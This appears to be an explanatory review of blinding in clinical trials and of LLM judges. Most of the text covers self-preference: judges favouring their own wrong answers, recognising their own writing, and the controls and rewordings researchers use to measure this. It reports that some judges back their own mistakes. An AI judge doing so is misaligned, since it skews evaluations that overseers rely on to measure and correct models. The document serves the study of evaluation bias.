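*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviews 21 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor both scored the same yes-or-no outcome. The trials included 4,391 patients, and in most trials both assessors scored every patient. This is much like grading the same answer with and without a label.

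The researchers compared the assessors using odds ratios. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number for whom it succeeded. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a smaller number means a more effective treatment. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatments' benefits by about 36% on this scale.

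A few changed verdicts are enough to produce a bias of that size. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and the unblinded assessor differs from the blinded one only in counting 10 more treated patients as successes:

| Assessor | Failures, treated | Failures, control | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Unblinded | 30 | 50 | 0.43 |

The second odds ratio is 0.64 times the first, yet the two assessors agree on 190 of the 200 patients, or 95%. In the real trials, changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the assessors' estimates. By the same arithmetic, a grader who knows which of two AI systems wrote each answer might agree with a blinded grader on nearly every answer and still give a badly wrong estimate of the difference between the systems.

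The actual assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, less often than those in the example. Much of this disagreement was probably ordinary inconsistency, but the median rate of disagreement was higher in treated groups (28%) than in control groups (16%). Unblinded assessors were more optimistic than blinded assessors, especially about patients who had received the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures among those patients and 18% fewer among controls.

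*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* brings together reviews that found a similar bias in other types of outcome. On rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. For the time until an event, the ratio of unblinded to blinded estimates was 0.73.

Blinding stops an assessor's errors from depending on the treatment, but it does not necessarily make the assessor right about more patients. A blinded assessor can still misjudge a wound, so blinded assessments are not ground truth. Errors unrelated to treatment tend to blur a real difference between the groups, while errors that depend on the treatment can create a difference where none exists.

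### Why a comparison across trials found no effect

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reached an apparently different result. Hróbjartsson also worked on this study, known as MetaBLIND, which compared trials that had used blinding with trials that had not. It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined several trials of a similar treatment.

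The analysis of assessor blinding covered 397 trials with subjective outcomes, about half of them blinded. The average odds ratio in unblinded trials was 1.01 times that in blinded trials, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.18. The bias also showed no sign of growing with subjectivity. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of the expected pattern, although both estimates were imprecise.

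One explanation is that blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions, with a wide range of patients and little control over whether they take the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Suppose a tightly controlled, blinded trial finds an odds ratio of 0.60. Under everyday conditions, the same treatment has a true odds ratio of 0.80, but bias from unblinded assessors multiplies it by 0.75, so the second trial also reports 0.60. The ratio of the two reported odds ratios is 1, even though the assessors in the second trial were biased.

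This evidence alone is not conclusive. Unblinded trials also tend to have other weaknesses, such as poor concealment of which treatment the next patient will receive, which would normally make the benefits look larger. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several such factors, one at a time, and the results barely changed. They acknowledge that unmeasured factors could still have hidden an effect.

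Another explanation is that the two studies covered different kinds of trial. Most of the 21 trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure, and 17 had clearly subjective outcomes. Almost two thirds of the MetaBLIND trials tested drugs. Researchers might also be more likely to use two sets of assessors when they already suspect that knowing the treatment will influence assessments. The bias could then be large in the trials Hróbjartsson and colleagues found and small in a typical trial.

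Poor information about blinding would also pull the MetaBLIND result towards no effect. An assessor described as blinded may have guessed the treatment, and the researchers had to infer some trials' blinding from incomplete reports. The two results are also less contradictory than they look from the averages, because a true ratio of 0.90, an exaggeration of 10%, falls inside both intervals.

Some later comparisons across trials have found an effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled earlier studies covering 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found that trials with unblinded assessors may overestimate benefits. Its researchers had low confidence in this finding, but moderate confidence in the same conclusion from comparisons within trials. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* matched trials by drug, dose and comparison treatment.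 The odds ratio for harms in trials with unblinded participants was 0.68 times that in blinded trials. This result concerns participants, not assessors, but it shows that an effect can appear when trials are more closely matched.

We would give more weight to comparisons within trials when judging whether knowing the treatment changes a verdict, because they hold the patients constant. MetaBLIND is a useful reason not to assume that the bias is equally large everywhere. Researchers studying AI answers rarely have to accept this trade-off, since they can show the same answer to some graders with its label and to others without it.

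In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how seeing authors' names affects peer review. They randomly divided a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups and let only one group see who had written each paper. Each of the 500 papers was meant to get two reviews from each group. After adjusting for quality, as measured by the blinded reviews, reviewers who saw the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author, 1.58 times for authors from top universities and 2.10 times for authors from top companies. Average scores were about the same in both groups, so the names mainly changed which papers did well. The adjustment for quality was imperfect, because the scores of two blinded reviewers had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, some of that difference in quality could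 appear in these figures as bias.

### When a source's record is evidence

Tomkins and colleagues leave open whether a reviewer is wrong to use an institution's reputation as a clue to a paper's quality. Names can help a grader pick the correct answer, as they can for model judges, and the sources' past accuracy determines by how much. Suppose source A answers 90% of questions correctly and source B answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. On 100 questions, we would expect:

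| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 54 | 36 |
| A wrong | 6 | 4 |

Exactly one source is right on 42 questions, and A is right on 36 of them. A grader who knows only the two records and that exactly one answer is correct should therefore be 86% confident in A. The argument doesn't depend much on A and B failing independently. The figure can rise to 100% if they tend to fail on the same questions, and it falls only to 80% if they fail on different questions as often as these records allow.

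Reading the answers adds evidence, but may not add enough to change the verdict. Before reading, the record gives odds of 36 to 6, or 6 to 1, in favour of A. Suppose a blinded grader picks the correct answer 75% of the time, whichever source wrote it. If this grader prefers B's answer, that is 3 to 1 evidence for B, which combined with the record still leaves odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A. The grader would be right most often by always choosing A, which gives 86% accuracy instead of 75%.

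A patient who gets conflicting advice from two doctors has good reason to consider their records. In this example, a grader should trust the text over the record only if their blinded accuracy was above 86%.

But a grader who always chooses A can't measure how good A is, just as a model judge that follows names can't detect an improvement. Suppose A gets worse and answers only 60% of questions correctly, the same as the other source. Each source would then be the only correct one on 24 questions out of 100, but this grader would still give A all 48 disagreements.

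A blinded grader with 75% accuracy would notice the decline. Before the decline, this grader would give A 27 of the 36 disagreements that A deserved to win, plus 1.5 of the 6 that it did not, for a total of 28.5 out of 42, or 68%. Afterwards, A's share would fall to 50%. The evaluator can even correct for the grader's mistakes if the accuracy rate is known:

A's true share = (A's observed share − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25)

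An observed share of 67.9% gives the correct figure, 85.7%. The blinded grader misjudges more individual answers, but the total still contains information about A. No formula can recover that information from verdicts that would be the same whatever A had written.

The problem gets worse if such verdicts are used to update the record. If the grader gives A all 42 disagreements and correctly grades the other 58 questions, A will appear to be right 96% of the time and B 54%. With these records, the odds in favour of A on the next disagreement rise from 6:1 to about 20:1, even though the grader has learned nothing new about either source.

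The same problem arises in clinical trials. If earlier research suggests that a drug works, knowing that a patient received it is some evidence that the patient has improved. A doctor might reasonably use that evidence when a scan is hard to read, but an assessor in a trial of the drug should not. The trial is meant to test whether the drug works, and the assessor would be putting the expected answer into the data.

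The argument for using a source's record applies only when the record is relevant. Nahar and colleagues assigned their labels at random, so "human" gave participants no information about which comments contained fallacies. Their experiment shows the harm of trusting an uninformative label, and they suggest that future studies test informative ones. Even a true label such as "human" or "AI" covers authors of very different ability, so it is usually much weaker evidence than a record on similar questions.

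An evaluator who needs both a measurement and a decision can collect the blinded grade before revealing the source. In Tomkins and colleagues' study, the conference showed blinded reviewers the authors' names once the experiment had ended and discussion began. These reviewers later changed 41 scores, while reviewers who had known the names from the start changed 32, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original scores could still be used to measure the effect of the names. For AI systems, someone can also use the blinded grades later to choose between two answers.

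## Models that judge their own answers to questions with known solutions

A judge may favour its own answers even when it isn't told which ones they are. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. In one test it chose which summary it thought was better, and in another which it thought it had written. The researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the summaries.

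GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were less accurate at first, but both passed 90% after training on examples from 500 articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was close to linear.

The researchers took this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line. This makes it less likely that the recognition training itself created the pattern, but recognition and preference could still have a common cause. For example, recognition training also made the models more confident in their choices, which could push both scores away from 50%.

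A more basic problem is that a better model should often prefer itself. If GPT-4 writes the better summary 80% of the time, a perfect judge will choose GPT-4's summary 80% of the time, whoever that judge is. Summaries have no ground truth, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality. They did have an indirect argument. Suppose model A's summary is better on a share a of pairs and model B's on the other 1 − a. If A chooses its own summary on a share P of pairs and B chooses its own on a share Q, their combined excess is

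(P − a) + (Q − (1 − a)) = P + Q − 1

The unknown quality a cancels out of the sum of P and Q. For every pair of models in the study, that sum was more than 1, so together the two models chose their own summaries too often. The sum doesn't show which model was responsible, or whether recognition contributed.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using questions with known answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (from MMLU) and a set of programming tasks with automatic tests (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families judged their own answers against those of seven comparison models, from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The prompts left out the models' names, and each judge graded every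 pair in both orders. The result counted as a tie if the judge chose different answers in the two orders, but if it chose an answer in one order and called a tie in the other, the choice counted.

On a pair with exactly one correct answer, a judge that chooses its own is either right or wrong to do so. Chen and colleagues measured the two cases separately:

- Legitimate self-preference is the share of the judge's choices for its own answer on which that answer was correct.
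- Harmful self-preference is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge and a correct one from the rival on which the judge still chose its own.

Legitimate and harmful self-preference can both be high because they are percentages of different sets of pairs. If a judge's answer is the correct one on 95 of 100 pairs and it always chooses itself, its legitimate self-preference is 95%, because 95 of its 100 choices are right. Its harmful self-preference is 100%, because it also chooses itself on all 5 pairs where its answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the 11 models on mathematics, came close to this pattern on MATH500, with 97.3% legitimate and 86.2% harmful self-preference.

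Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. Chen and colleagues concluded that better generators are generally better judges, but part of this correlation is automatic. The judge in the example above picks the correct answer 95% of the time without needing to read the answers. Against Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B picked the correct answer on 98.8% of pairs even though it chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong. It scored well because it was rarely wrong, so we can learn almost nothing from this figure about its ability to spot its own mistakes.

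The 86.2% also needs some care because it is an unweighted average over the seven rivals. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 100% of cases against the five weaker rivals, but in 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A strong model seldom loses to a weak one, so the 100% figures probably rest on very few questions. Other judges' results against weak rivals include 66.7%, 80.0% and 83.3%, which look like fractions of a few cases.

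In some of these cases, automatic scoring may have marked a correct answer wrong because of its formatting, a problem that Tan and colleagues screened for when they built JudgeBench. If so, such errors would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent failures than of a weak model's, because the strong model has fewer failures overall. This could contribute to another of Chen and colleagues' findings, that on mathematics and factual questions the stronger models were more likely to back their own answer when it was wrong.

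### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

A judge that picks at random will choose its own wrong answer half the time, so its harmful self-preference will be about 50% even though it doesn't favour itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, to separate poor judgment from favouritism. They call the result an evaluator quality baseline.

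Let s(own) be the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over a rival's correct one, averaged over both orders. Let s(other) be the probability that it votes for another model's wrong answer over the same correct one. For each question, the surplus is

Δ = s(own) − s(other)

If several other models also got the question wrong, s(other) is the average probability the judge gives their answers. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.60, and gives two other models' wrong answers 0.35 and 0.45. Then s(other) is 0.40 and the surplus, Δ, is 0.20. A coin-tossing judge has a surplus of zero. The researchers averaged Δ over all such questions and used a paired t-test, which divides the average by its standard error, to check whether the average was above zero.

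On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1% of the vote. After the researchers subtracted its votes for other models' wrong answers, 20.0 points remained. The 20.0 is a difference between two voting rates, so it implies that other models' wrong answers received about 34.1%. Some other results were:

| Judge | Test | Own wrong answers | Others' wrong answers (implied) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
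| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |

The 54.1% is lower than Chen and colleagues' 86.2% for the same judge and test, mainly because the studies count differently. Chen and colleagues used final verdicts and weighted every rival equally, while Roytburg and colleagues used vote probabilities and appear to have pooled the questions, which gives more weight to the strong rivals that beat Qwen more often.

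The Qwen2.5-72B result on MATH500 is based on only 20 questions. Its p-value of 0.00037 implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points, so the surplus is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, Chen's and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers exceed "gold judgments" of their quality. They concluded that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. The surplus was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

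The 89.6% matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 published results, leaving out those for news summaries. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's fall from 54.1 to 20.0 is a reduction of 63.0%. Negative surpluses count as reductions of more than 100%, so they raise the average. If every negative surplus counted as zero and the results were pooled, the reduction would still be about 85%. The conference's lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* instead describes the 89.6% as the share of reported instances without true self-preference, which would be hard to reconcile with half of the results staying significant.

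Judges varied widely around the average. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured self-preference on the three tests with known answers. The larger models in this study kept the most, and evaluators tend to choose strong models as judges.

The control also affects how to interpret an experiment by Mahbub and Feng, who reworded answers to make it harder to recognise which model wrote them. On the same reading questions, with the control applied, only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers, with a surplus of 6.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of −6.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B one of −7.6. Both gave fewer votes to their own wrong answers than to other models', so they showed no net favouritism that rewording could remove.

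### Where the control could go wrong

A replacement answer can be wrong in a different way from the judge's own answer. Suppose the correct answer is 10, the judge answered 12 and the other model answered 7. If the judge works out 12 again while grading, it will prefer 12 to 7 whoever wrote them. The surplus then includes the effect of the judge repeating its error, as well as any preference for its own text.

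To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only replacements that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tests with known answers, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, which suggests that agreement on the answer caused part of it. But Qwen2.5-32B's surplus hardly changed (11.6 and 11.8 points), and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. So agreement on the final answer does not seem to explain the whole surplus in large models.

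The researchers describe this check and another, which used only replacements from models of similar ability, as consistent with their main results. They say only two judges changed sign, and only when both values were within 5 points of zero. But their table shows four judges changing sign in at least one check, some with values more than 5 points from zero. The table is also hard to reconcile with the main results for Gemma-2-27B, which had a small positive surplus on all three tests in those results but an average of −6.8 points in this table. The conclusion about large judges doesn't depend on these cases, but the results for judges near zero look fragile.

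On open-ended tasks, the replacement may be better than the judge's own answer. Roytburg and colleagues required only that both answers lose to the same reference answer, and one losing answer can be much better than another. This may have affected their re-test of the news summaries. GPT-4's surplus was −17.8 points on one set of articles and −22.8 on the other, so it strongly preferred other models' losing summaries to its own. The replacements came from DeepSeek-V3 and two models based on Llama-3.1-405B, all newer than the GPT-4 used in the original study. If the newer models' summaries were better, GPT-4 was right to prefer them, and the negative surplus could hide some self-preference.

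The control also can't use questions that only the judge got wrong, because there is no other model's wrong answer to substitute. The judge's mistakes could be most distinctive on those questions, so leaving them out might understate the surplus.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answers to mathematics problems against correct ones from Mistral-7B, it gave its own 99.6% of the vote. It also gave other models' wrong answers about 94.7%. The judge was almost certain in both comparisons that Mistral was wrong, so "uncertainty" may be the wrong name for what the control removes.

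Roytburg and colleagues support the uncertainty explanation with entropy, which Wang and colleagues also used to measure how mixed a judge's verdicts were. Here it is calculated from p, the probability that a judge votes for the wrong answer. Judges that were divided about their own wrong answers tended to be just as divided about other models' (the correlation was 0.85). However, entropy is the same for p and 1 − p. A judge that voted for its own wrong answers 80% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 20% of the time would have an entropy of 0.72 bits in both cases, despite strongly preferring its own. Similar entropy therefore can't rule out self-preference.

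### Reasoning before the verdict

In the experiments described so far, Chen and colleagues' judges gave verdicts without reasoning. When the researchers asked five of them to reason step by step first, harmful self-preference fell for every judge on every test. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 56.9% to 19.3% on MATH500. The effect was smaller on factual questions, where it fell from 68.4% to 63.3% for Qwen2.5-14B.

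Chen and colleagues also tested versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to produce long chains of reasoning, and the figures fell further, to 17.0% and 53.1%. This comparison is less controlled because the reasoning models judged their own new answers, so the wrong answers changed along with the judge.

Harmful self-preference can fall without the judge choosing the correct answer instead, because the judge could call a tie, which Chen and colleagues' measure doesn't count as harmful. A judge could also start rejecting its own answers more often in general, including correct ones. Their detailed results on reasoning cover only cases where the judge was wrong, so they can't rule this out.

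Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control. The surplus for a judge's own wrong answers, in percentage points, was:

| Judge | MATH500, verdict only | MATH500, reasoning | MMLU, verdict only | MMLU, reasoning | MBPP+, verdict only | MBPP+, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
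| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The researchers call the results inconsistent and say that self-preference rose on MMLU. The uncorrected votes did rise there for four of the five judges, but the surplus, their preferred measure, fell for all five. Across the three tests, the surplus fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, and three of the four increases were on mathematics. The runs with reasoning also included far more cases (for example, 148 instead of 29 for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500), so changes of a few points may mean little.

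The two studies disagree even before the correction. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning cut Qwen2.5-7B's support for its own wrong mathematics answers by about two thirds, while Roytburg and colleagues found a drop from 49.7% to 46.6%. Both studies used nearly identical prompts. Ties and vote probabilities may explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

Reasoning could also make verdicts more accurate without reducing the surplus. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, and reasoning lowers these rates to 30% and 20%. The surplus is still 10 points, but the judge votes for its own wrong answers half as often, so reasoning would be worthwhile for an evaluator who wants correct grades.

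Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that training models to reason can make them worse at checking their own answers. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions with known answers. Each model saw a question and one proposed answer, then reasoned about the answer before accepting or rejecting it. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, the versions trained to reason accepted more of their own wrong answers than the versions without that training, although they rejected fewer of their own correct ones. The versions trained to reason were also much better at checking answers from other model families.

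Lu and colleagues measure the usefulness of a check as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and accepts 90% of its correct answers. If it also accepts 30% of its wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 70% of its wrong answers, the gain is only 6 points.

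The gain from self-checking was close to zero for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. One reason may be that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases like "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model probably can't detect the mistakes that remain after such a check.

### Why a judge might back its own mistake

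The researchers in this field have proposed at least four explanations. A judge might recognise its own text and favour it. It might favour text that it finds predictable, which its own text usually is. It might make the same mistake again while grading, and so believe the wrong answer. Or it might be bad at judging the question, whoever wrote the answers. Comparing the judge's wrong answer with other models' wrong answers helps to separate these:

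| Explanation | Surplus over a different wrong answer? | Surplus over the same wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Yes | Yes |
| Familiar text | Yes, if its own text is more predictable | Yes, if its own wording is more predictable |
| Shared belief | Yes | Little or none |
| Poor judgment in general | No | No |

The four can operate together. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that poor judgment explains most of the votes for wrong answers, but the surplus that large judges kept over identical wrong answers suggests that something about the text also matters.

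The evidence for familiarity comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). It measures predictability by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Almost all the judges favoured answers with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written them. This would explain self-preference without any recognition. But a predictable answer may also be clearer or more often correct, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias.

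Later results suggest that familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the coding benchmark, self-preference was more clearly related to self-recognition than to familiarity, and the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge correctly identified as its own. This correlation does not show that self-recognition causes self-preference, because a judge might say it wrote an answer because it agrees with it.

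The clearest support for shared belief comes from a study of medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about scans and other images. Each model then judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told which model had written it. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. A judge that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

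Jin and colleagues also asked each model to answer the question again without showing it the earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. The model had no text to recognise or familiar wording to favour, so it must have been misreading the image in the same way. The researchers say that their acceptance results don't identify a cause, and the models could also have had other reasons to accept their own errors.

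A judge can also share a mistaken belief with another model, even if it has never seen that model's answer before. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were and found that a judge accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

On open-ended tasks, some judges instead favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare answers that two other judges had scored as almost equal. For each model, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs of other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, by up to 31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Nine favoured other models' answers,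 most of all Claude Sonnet 4.5, at −23 points, and three were near zero.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for a style, although they intended it to. They count how often the judge chooses a designated answer in both orders, and each answer in a pair is designated in turn. A judge that always prefers long answers scores 1 when the long answer is designated and 0 when the short one is, so it averages one half. A judge that always prefers short answers also averages one half. The baseline therefore adjusts only for verdicts that depend on order, and a judge that both writes and prefers long answers will still appear to favour itself.

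### What hiding names can still do

All these studies measured self-preference with names already hidden, so hiding names can't remove the bias they found. It can stop labels from adding further bias, which can shift scores in either direction. But a judge that works out 12 when the answer is 10 will prefer an answer of 12 whether or not it sees a name. To catch the mistake, it needs information it didn't use when working out its own answer, such as a test or a known solution.

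A more specific question can sometimes supply that information. Jin and colleagues studied cases where a model had accepted its answer but gave a different one on a second attempt. They hid both answers and asked the model to look only for the visual detail that would decide between them. This reversed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The model had the same image and the same abilities as before, so it was able to catch at least some of its own mistakes.

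The accuracy an evaluator could gain by removing self-preference depends on the opponent. For example, a judge with a surplus of 20 points, like Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, might grade 100 pairs that each contain exactly one correct answer. Against a weak rival, the judge's own answer might be wrong in 5 pairs, so removing the surplus would correct one verdict. Against an equal rival, its answer would be wrong in 50 pairs, and removing the surplus would correct 10 verdicts.

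A cruder correction might lower the judge's votes for its own answers by 20 points, whether or not those answers are right. Against the weak rival, this would correct one verdict and spoil 19, making the judge less accurate. Against the equal rival, it would correct 10 and spoil 10, so the judge would favour its own answers less but be no more accurate.

These estimates come from judges released in 2024, and the newest judge in Roytburg and colleagues' tests was Llama 4 Scout, from 2025. Current judges make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the best two judges chose the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs. It is unclear whether such judges still favour their own mistakes. Because they make so few, an evaluator would need a large set of harder questions to find out.

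## Disguising a model's own answer by changing its wording

Even when an evaluator hides the author's name, the wording of an answer often identifies the model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that told responses by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart with 97.1% accuracy. Shuffling the words in each response barely lowered its accuracy, so much of the signal must lie in which words a model uses. Models from the same family are harder to separate. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier told Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 with 92.3% accuracy, but Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B with only 72.2% (guessing would give 50% in both cases).

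Unlike a classifier, which learns from labelled examples, a judge has only what it absorbed in training. That seemed to be very little in 2025, when *Know Thyself?* reported that models asked to name the exact author of a text scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. When asked only whether a text was their own, most scored below the 90% they would have got by always answering no.

By November 2026 the picture was very different. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then read one text at a time and named its author, with no list of candidates, no writing samples and no web access. They named the right developer, or the exact model, for these shares of texts:

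| Model naming the author | Developer, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Developer, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Even Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. But to pick out its own answer from a pair, a judge only needs some sign of which is closer to its own writing. Short answers to factual questions contain fewer such signs than stories do, so these figures probably overstate what a judge can recognise in ordinary grading.

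The strongest models cited some small signs of style, such as the spaces Claude puts around its dashes, and some signs of content. Claude's opinion pieces tend to grant an opposing point before countering it, and Gemini's news articles invent named sources. Changing a few words would leave these content habits in place, and they could still identify the model, as the choice of story ingredients did in Chae and colleagues' experiment.

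Style also passes from one model to another. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues say this is consistent with reports that some developers train their models on Claude's outputs. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) tested a Qwen model known to have learned from GPT. The paper's classifier, choosing among GPT, Claude and Gemini, attributed 93.6% of that model's texts to GPT. A judge may therefore find a rival's answer almost as familiar as its own.

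### Replacing two words in the judge's answer

If a judge favours an answer because it recognises the writing, a small change to the wording might remove that preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this on QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and four options per question. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered the questions, each choosing an option and giving a short reason. The same models then judged pairs of answers, with the passage provided but the answers' authors unnamed.

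The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer. Each judge graded every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which its verdict changed. On the remaining pairs, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer 73% of the time, although that answer was correct only 66% of the time. The two weakest models chose their own answers too rarely.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. On the 6,669 pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, saying it had written an answer and preferring that answer had a correlation of 0.63. If judges picked their own answer half the time in both tests, this correlation would mean the two choices matched on about 82% of pairs.

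The cause of the match is less clear. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models asked to pick out their own text chose the answer they thought was best. A judge that did this would show a strong correlation without recognising its own text. The reported correlation also appears to pool all five judges, and the stronger ones scored higher on both recognition and self-preference, which would raise it further.

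For the main test, Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. It had to choose words that did not appear in the question and were not stop words such as "the". The rival's answer stayed as it was. Accuracy rose for all five judges on pairs where their own answer was wrong, and four further judges showed the same pattern. In the table, the columns for correct verdicts cover those pairs, while the columns for recognition cover all pairs:

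| Judge | Correct verdicts, original | Correct verdicts, two words changed | Recognition, original | Recognition, two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

These are real gains for such a small edit, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The gains also don't closely match the drop in how often judges recognized their own answers. Mistral improved most, although it hardly ever identified its own answers even before the edit.

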